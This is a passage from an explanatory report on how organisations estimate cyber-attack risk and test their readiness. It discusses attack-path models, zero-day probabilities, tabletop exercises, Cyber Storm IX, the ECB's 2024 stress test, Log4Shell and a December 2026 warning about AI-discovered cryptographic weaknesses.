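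The link from damage to breach has a similar problem. Servers accounted for 62% of the breaches that the researchers could trace to a particular asset, and the model uses this figure as the chance that a compromised server leads to a breach. An asset that attackers rarely reach would get a low figure even if it leaked data every time they reached it. The model is more useful for comparing controls. When the researchers added controls in stages, identity controls such as a second login step produced the largest drop, from 61% to 40%, though the assumed strength of those controls is a judgement.

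CySecTool divides the number of recorded examples by ten to get a probability, which is a convention. Nine examples of targeted phishing emails give a probability of 90%, so eleven would give 110%. The analysts' ratings are also coarse. A control rated "very high" multiplies the probability of a step by 0.1, and one rated "low" multiplies it by 0.7. Two of the suggested sets of defences have route probabilities of 0.05059 and 0.05057, a difference much too small for such coarse ratings to support.

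The broad pattern, in which the cheap set provides most of the benefit, is more believable. The cheap set costs 269 of the tool's cost units, and the full set costs 2,042. If the probabilities were yearly and a successful attack cost $10 million, the first 269 units would reduce the expected yearly loss by $2.2 million, and the other 1,773 would reduce it by only $0.45 million. Buczkowski and colleagues say someone still needs to compare the tool's choices with those of practitioners.

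### Can anyone assign a probability to a zero-day?

Neither model gives zero-days their own probability. Muñoz-González and colleagues deliberately left them out. They could easily have added an attack path for an unknown flaw, but the only way they knew to estimate its probability was to ask the network's administrator for a subjective figure. Albanese and colleagues trace this objection to a 2006 paper by McHugh, who argued that zero-days can't be measured because programmers introduce flaws and attackers find them in ways that are too unpredictable.

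Some researchers have proposed numbers anyway. *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) uses a default of about 13%, the share of flaws in the National Vulnerability Database whose recorded dates suggest they had existed unknown long enough to be useful to an attacker. This figure describes flaws that people eventually found, not the chance that an attacker has a working exploit for a given machine. In the hospital's calculation, a 13% chance of a breach would favour segmentation by $40,000, while 12% would count against it by the same amount, so the decision would depend on a figure that doesn't measure the chance of a breach.

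*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) fits a smooth curve to loss data and treats the probability of losses above the acceptable limit as the likelihood of a zero-day. An analyst who thinks the result is too low can add more pessimistic observations, but the new result then partly reflects how pessimistic the analyst already was.

In *Uncertainty in security*, Dekker (2025) extends the objection to cyber risk calculations in general. He argues that defenders know too little about their flaws, controls and past incidents to estimate either the probability or the damage of future ones, and that these calculations therefore work only over short periods and in isolated, well-defined settings.

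The threshold is a partial reply, because using it requires much less than a probability. The planner can decide once she has good reason to think that successful attacks happen more often than once in seven and a half years. Ranges and sensitivity tests also help by showing whether a disputed number matters, but they can give false comfort. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) varied the degree of confidence in a substitute probability and found that the result changed by at most 2.46%. This shows that the degree of confidence hardly mattered, but not that the probability was right.

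These replies fail if the plausible range includes the threshold and no affordable study could narrow it. Minimax regret still gives an answer, but it may depend on which rates and options the planner happened to list. These replies also fail under ignorance in Kutej and Rass's sense. If a new kind of attack could pass through the internal firewalls, the $2 million figure would be wrong, and a careful range for the attack rate would not help.

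The hospital's calculation also assumes the same attack rate with and without segmentation, but attackers may react to the change. Some might move on to an easier hospital, while others might look for a flaw in the new firewalls. To account for this, *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) also models the attacker's aims and chances as the defender sees them. This requires more inputs, and some of the existing ones already rest on expert judgement alone.

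Dekker's account also suggests how thresholds can mislead. He says managers are easily persuaded that another control will help, and nobody can disprove the claim that removing one would make the system less secure, so controls pile up. The hospital could make this worse by testing each purchase separately. Suppose a second control costs $1 million and halves the loss from any breach. Without segmentation, it would save $5 million per breach and pay for itself if the chance of a breach were above 20%. After segmentation, it would save only $1 million per breach, so it would break even only if a breach were certain.

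Thresholds are least useful for rare disasters. Suppose one flaw could disable hospitals across a country at a cost of $10 billion, and a defence costing $1 million a year would prevent it. The defence is worth buying if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000, but hospital records cover far too few years to show whether it is.

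## What have scenario exercises achieved in practice?

The hospital's planner estimated that segmentation would cut the cost of a breach from $10 million to $2 million. That estimate depends on firewalls and on staff who notice the intruder, cut the right connections and restore the data. Organisations check whether staff can do this by running scenario exercises, in which staff respond to an invented attack.

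### An exercise at the hospital

Suppose the hospital holds an exercise about Larkspur. The organiser first decides that an attacker has used an unknown flaw in the server and that the vendor has no patch. She then decides how severe the attack is. If the staff catch the intruder within an hour, they won't learn much, and if he has destroyed every copy of every record, nothing they decide can help. So she chooses an intruder who got in three weeks ago and has corrupted the billing database, and a vendor who needs five days to write a patch.

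The staff then work through detection, containment and recovery. The night technician would see an alert but wouldn't know whom to call. He would want to disconnect Larkspur, but doctors send patient letters through it, and nobody is sure who can authorise disconnecting it. The latest backups may contain the attacker's changes, so the staff decide to restore one from a month ago, which takes four hours according to the written plan. Afterwards the organiser records the changes to make and assigns each one a deadline and a person responsible. For example, the technician gets a phone number to call, and the night manager gets the authority to disconnect the server.

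This is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through their decisions without touching any systems. It revealed the missing phone number, but everyone accepted the four-hour figure without checking it. If the database holds six terabytes and the hospital can restore half a terabyte an hour, restoring it would take 12 hours. The staff would probably discover that only by doing the restore.

Other methods test different things, but all start from an assumed failure. Unlike the calculated network scenarios, most also depend on how people respond.

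| Method | Who takes part | What they do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Staff or officials | Discuss their decisions | Gaps in plans |
| Functional exercise | Staff in their usual jobs | Carry out their procedures in a simulated attack | Delays and misunderstandings |
| Regulator's stress test | Companies under supervision | Show how they would recover from a prescribed failure | Findings for each company |
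| Insurer's loss scenario | Analysts | Calculate the damage | A range of losses |

Governments use tabletop exercises too. In July 2026, members of the US Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). In October, DiMolfetta (2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*) reported that the organisers of a cyber-conflict exercise thought Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taiwan without starting a war. Like any what-if scenario, the exercise couldn't show how likely such attacks are.

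### Cyber Storm IX

The US government has run an exercise called Cyber Storm roughly every two years since 2006. The ninth, in April 2024, was a functional exercise with more than 2,200 participants over three days, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). Participants came from 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states, 11 partner countries and more than 100 companies. Food and agriculture was the main target, with 30 private organisations taking part. Players stayed at their normal workplaces while a control team near Washington ran the attack and a simulation of social media. The organisers had prepared some players through three seminars and three tabletop exercises.

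In the scenario, a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes broke into cloud services by exploiting the players' careless software development and poor control over who could log in. Its tool, ADAMWare, combined flaws from a 2016 leak of hacking software with undisclosed exploits (zero-days). Some organisations should have been harder to attack because they had few applications open to the internet, so the organisers sent them the tool by phishing email or through an infected website instead. This kept everyone in the exercise but meant nobody could learn how often good defences would have kept the attackers out.

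CISA reported eight findings, each with recommendations from the participants. The most specific finding concerned how cloud providers and their customers divide work. Many customers were surprised by how little of their data a provider can see during an incident, so they would have waited for help the provider couldn't give. Participants also didn't understand the federal government's procedures for coordinating a response to a major attack, and they wanted a simpler way to report incidents.

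These discoveries are useful, and a company can act on the first one in an afternoon by reading its contract. CISA also listed stronger preparedness among the exercise's achievements, but its evidence consisted of observations, questionnaires and debriefings. These can show that people learned something during the three days, but not that they responded better to an attack a year later.

### The European Central Bank's stress test

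The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and in 2024 it tested how 109 of them would recover from a cyberattack. It told the banks to assume that every preventive measure had failed and that the attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks therefore couldn't pass by arguing that such an attack was unlikely.

All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and sent in documents. The ECB also required 28 of them, chosen to represent different kinds of bank and different countries, to carry out a real recovery of their computer systems, prove that it had worked, and receive a visit from supervisors. A bank with the hospital's problem could have written "four hours" on the questionnaire, but a real recovery would probably have shown that it needed twelve.

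The ECB reported in July 2024 that the banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. Some had to prepare for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery time targets, or work out how much they depended on outside technology suppliers. Supervisors gave each bank its own findings and used them in that year's regular review. In several cases the bank had already fixed the problem or planned to.

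Unlike the organiser of a voluntary exercise, a regulator can insist on changes. The stress test is therefore better evidence of changes than Cyber Storm, although the published results don't show how many weaknesses the banks fixed or whether any bank has since recovered faster from a real attack.

### An insurer's loss scenario

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, wants to know how much a single attack could cost if it damaged thousands of businesses at once. Many customers would claim at the same time, as with the insurer of 100 hospitals.

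In October 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system. They estimated the damage to 107 national economies at three levels of severity. The world economy would lose $2.2 trillion over five years at the lowest level and $16 trillion at the highest, with a weighted average of $3.5 trillion.

The scenario's average estimated loss is nearly 400 times the roughly $9 billion that customers then paid each year for cyber insurance, so businesses and governments would have to bear most of the loss themselves. That conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off. The scenario is much less useful for pricing insurance, because its highest loss estimate is about seven times its lowest and nobody has records of a comparable attack.

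It is also hard to identify anything that insurers changed because of the Lloyd's scenario. In August 2022, over a year before it published the scenario, Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies.

### Log4Shell as a test of preparation

In December 2021, defenders had to respond to a flaw in Log4j that few of them could have predicted. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events, and thousands of products contain it. An attacker who got a program to record a specially written line of text, such as a false username, could make Log4j fetch the attacker's code from another computer and run it. The flaw, known as Log4Shell, had been in the library since 2013.

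The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reviewed the response to the Log4j vulnerability in July 2022. It found that the organisations that responded best knew where they used Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act on that knowledge. Few organisations could do so quickly enough. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

A list of products wasn't enough to find Log4j, which was often hidden inside them. Suppose the hospital has 300 products and needs two hours to check each one for the library, or 600 hours in total. If it already had a list of the components in every product, called a software bill of materials, a search would take minutes, and staff could spend their time on the 20 affected products. The list would have helped more than once, because Log4j's developers had to issue several further fixes that month. The board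 supported using these lists but called for better tools, because the lists were not yet easy to use.

Limits on outgoing traffic could help even an organisation that did not know where its copies of Log4j were. A web server has to answer visitors, but it seldom needs to start a connection to an unknown computer. A firewall that blocked such connections would have stopped the usual form of the attack, though not every variant. An organisation could have arrived at this defence in a tabletop exercise in 2020 by asking what a hijacked web server could contact.

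It's easy in hindsight to pick out the preparations that matched what happened. Organisations with good inventories probably also had larger security teams, so the board's findings don't show how much the inventories alone helped. The board also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. Preparation may partly explain this, but so may the emergency work that December or the attackers' preferences. Many victims also had no duty to report an attack, so some attacks may not have been counted.

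### The December 2026 warning

In December 2026, organisations had to respond to a warning about flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, without knowing which algorithms were affected. They had less information than defenders dealing with Log4Shell, who knew the name of the faulty component.

On 2 December, three US agencies said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a quick upgrade. The National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers.

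Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the algorithms. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also now plan to finish their own switch to post-quantum standards, which had been several years away, in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

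Anthropic and OpenAI didn't disclose whether they had found the same weaknesses. Any overlap would suggest that other laboratories could find those weaknesses too, but it would be less convincing evidence if both companies' models search in similar ways.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. He saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people whose devices update automatically won't need to do anything to get it.

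The warning was enough to support some decisions. The two most likely candidates are RSA and elliptic curves, the older methods that protect most websites. Post-quantum algorithms would replace both, so the hospital can start the switch without knowing which is weak. It can first list where it uses each algorithm. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that this is also among the first steps in the NSA's guidance.

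The hospital can also run two tabletop exercises without naming a specific algorithm. In the first, it assumes that an attacker can read encrypted traffic. Patient letters are then the first priority, because they must stay private for decades and an attacker can record them today to read later. In the second, it assumes that an attacker can forge digital signatures. The most urgent problem is then equipment that accepts any software update with a valid signature.

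It is harder for the hospital to decide how fast to move. If it knew that only elliptic curves were affected, it could use RSA as a temporary replacement and change its older equipment on the normal schedule. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA suggested larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded, but an outsider can't tell how much protection they would add. Organisations that know more have also chosen very different dates. The NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, three and a half years after the two companies plan to finish. The hospital can't simply copy either date, because the NCSC's is a limit for a whole country and the other is a plan for two rich technology companies.

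The missing details also left people guessing. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Soghoian (2026) collected several other opinions in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had flagged and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Attackers can read the same guidance, so even a partial warning may help them decide where to look.

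Soghoian worries that a rushed switch will cost more than a planned one and disable important systems. NIST (2026), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, asked for urgency and care. It also expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing separate research in which Anthropic had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind them. The attack isn't practical, but it is a good reason to make algorithms easy to replace. The NCSC calls this cryptographic agility and recommends it as part of the switch. An organisation that adopts the new standards but builds them permanently into its equipment could face the same problem again.

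It is much too early to judge whether the partial warning did more good than harm. Only a small group knows how close an attacker is to using the weaknesses, and most organisations have barely begun to respond.

### Do exercises improve the next response?

Most exercises produce plenty of feedback from participants, which is the easiest evidence to collect because organisers can hand out a questionnaire at the end. But participants may enjoy an exercise, feel better prepared and still forget the procedure by the time they need it.

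There is less evidence that exercises led to changes, and it is often incomplete. After-action reports usually contain recommendations, but readers need to know which ones organisations carried out. The ECB's follow-up is a better model because supervisors check whether changes were made. FedScoop's opinion article *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) argues for shared criteria that agencies and infrastructure operators could use to prove they can act together on a warning. An organisation could then repeat an exercise and use the criteria to measure whether its response had improved, at least under exercise conditions.

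Evidence about real incidents is the scarcest, and much of it comes from failures. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* describes how intruders entered a US federal agency through a published flaw in GeoServer, a mapping program, that the agency hadn't patched. The agency's response plan was outdated and untested, which delayed help from outside specialists. Feedbagel's *Lessons from CISA’s Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that CISA admitted in July 2026 that it had no plan for another incident, had missed a chance to prepare one, and had to write its procedures during the response. CISA had by then been sponsoring Cyber Storm for years, so running exercises for others evidently doesn't guarantee that an organisation is ready itself.

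A rehearsal would plausibly have helped in both cases, since even a short tabletop exercise tends to reveal that a plan is missing. The cases don't show how much time it would have saved, and organisations whose plans failed despite rehearsal may be less willing to publish what happened.

Surveys offer larger numbers but a weak comparison. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2022* put the average cost of a breach at $3.26 million for companies with a response team and a regularly tested plan, and $5.92 million for companies with neither. Exercises can't be credited with the whole $2.66 million difference, which also includes the effect of having a response team. Companies that test their plans probably also spend more on detecting intruders and keeping backups.

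No published study seems to have assigned organisations to exercises at random and then compared how they handled real attacks. Such a trial would be difficult. Suppose a health ministry picks 50 of 100 hospitals at random to hold a yearly exercise. If one hospital in ten has a serious break-in each year, each group would have about five incidents a year, and real incidents differ too much for so few to show whether the exercises helped.

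The ministry could learn more quickly with a surprise drill. Six months after the exercises, it could ask all 100 hospitals to restore a database from backup and time how long each one takes. The drill wouldn't show how staff cope with a live intruder, but a hospital that needs 12 hours to restore a database in a drill is unlikely to restore one in four during an attack.
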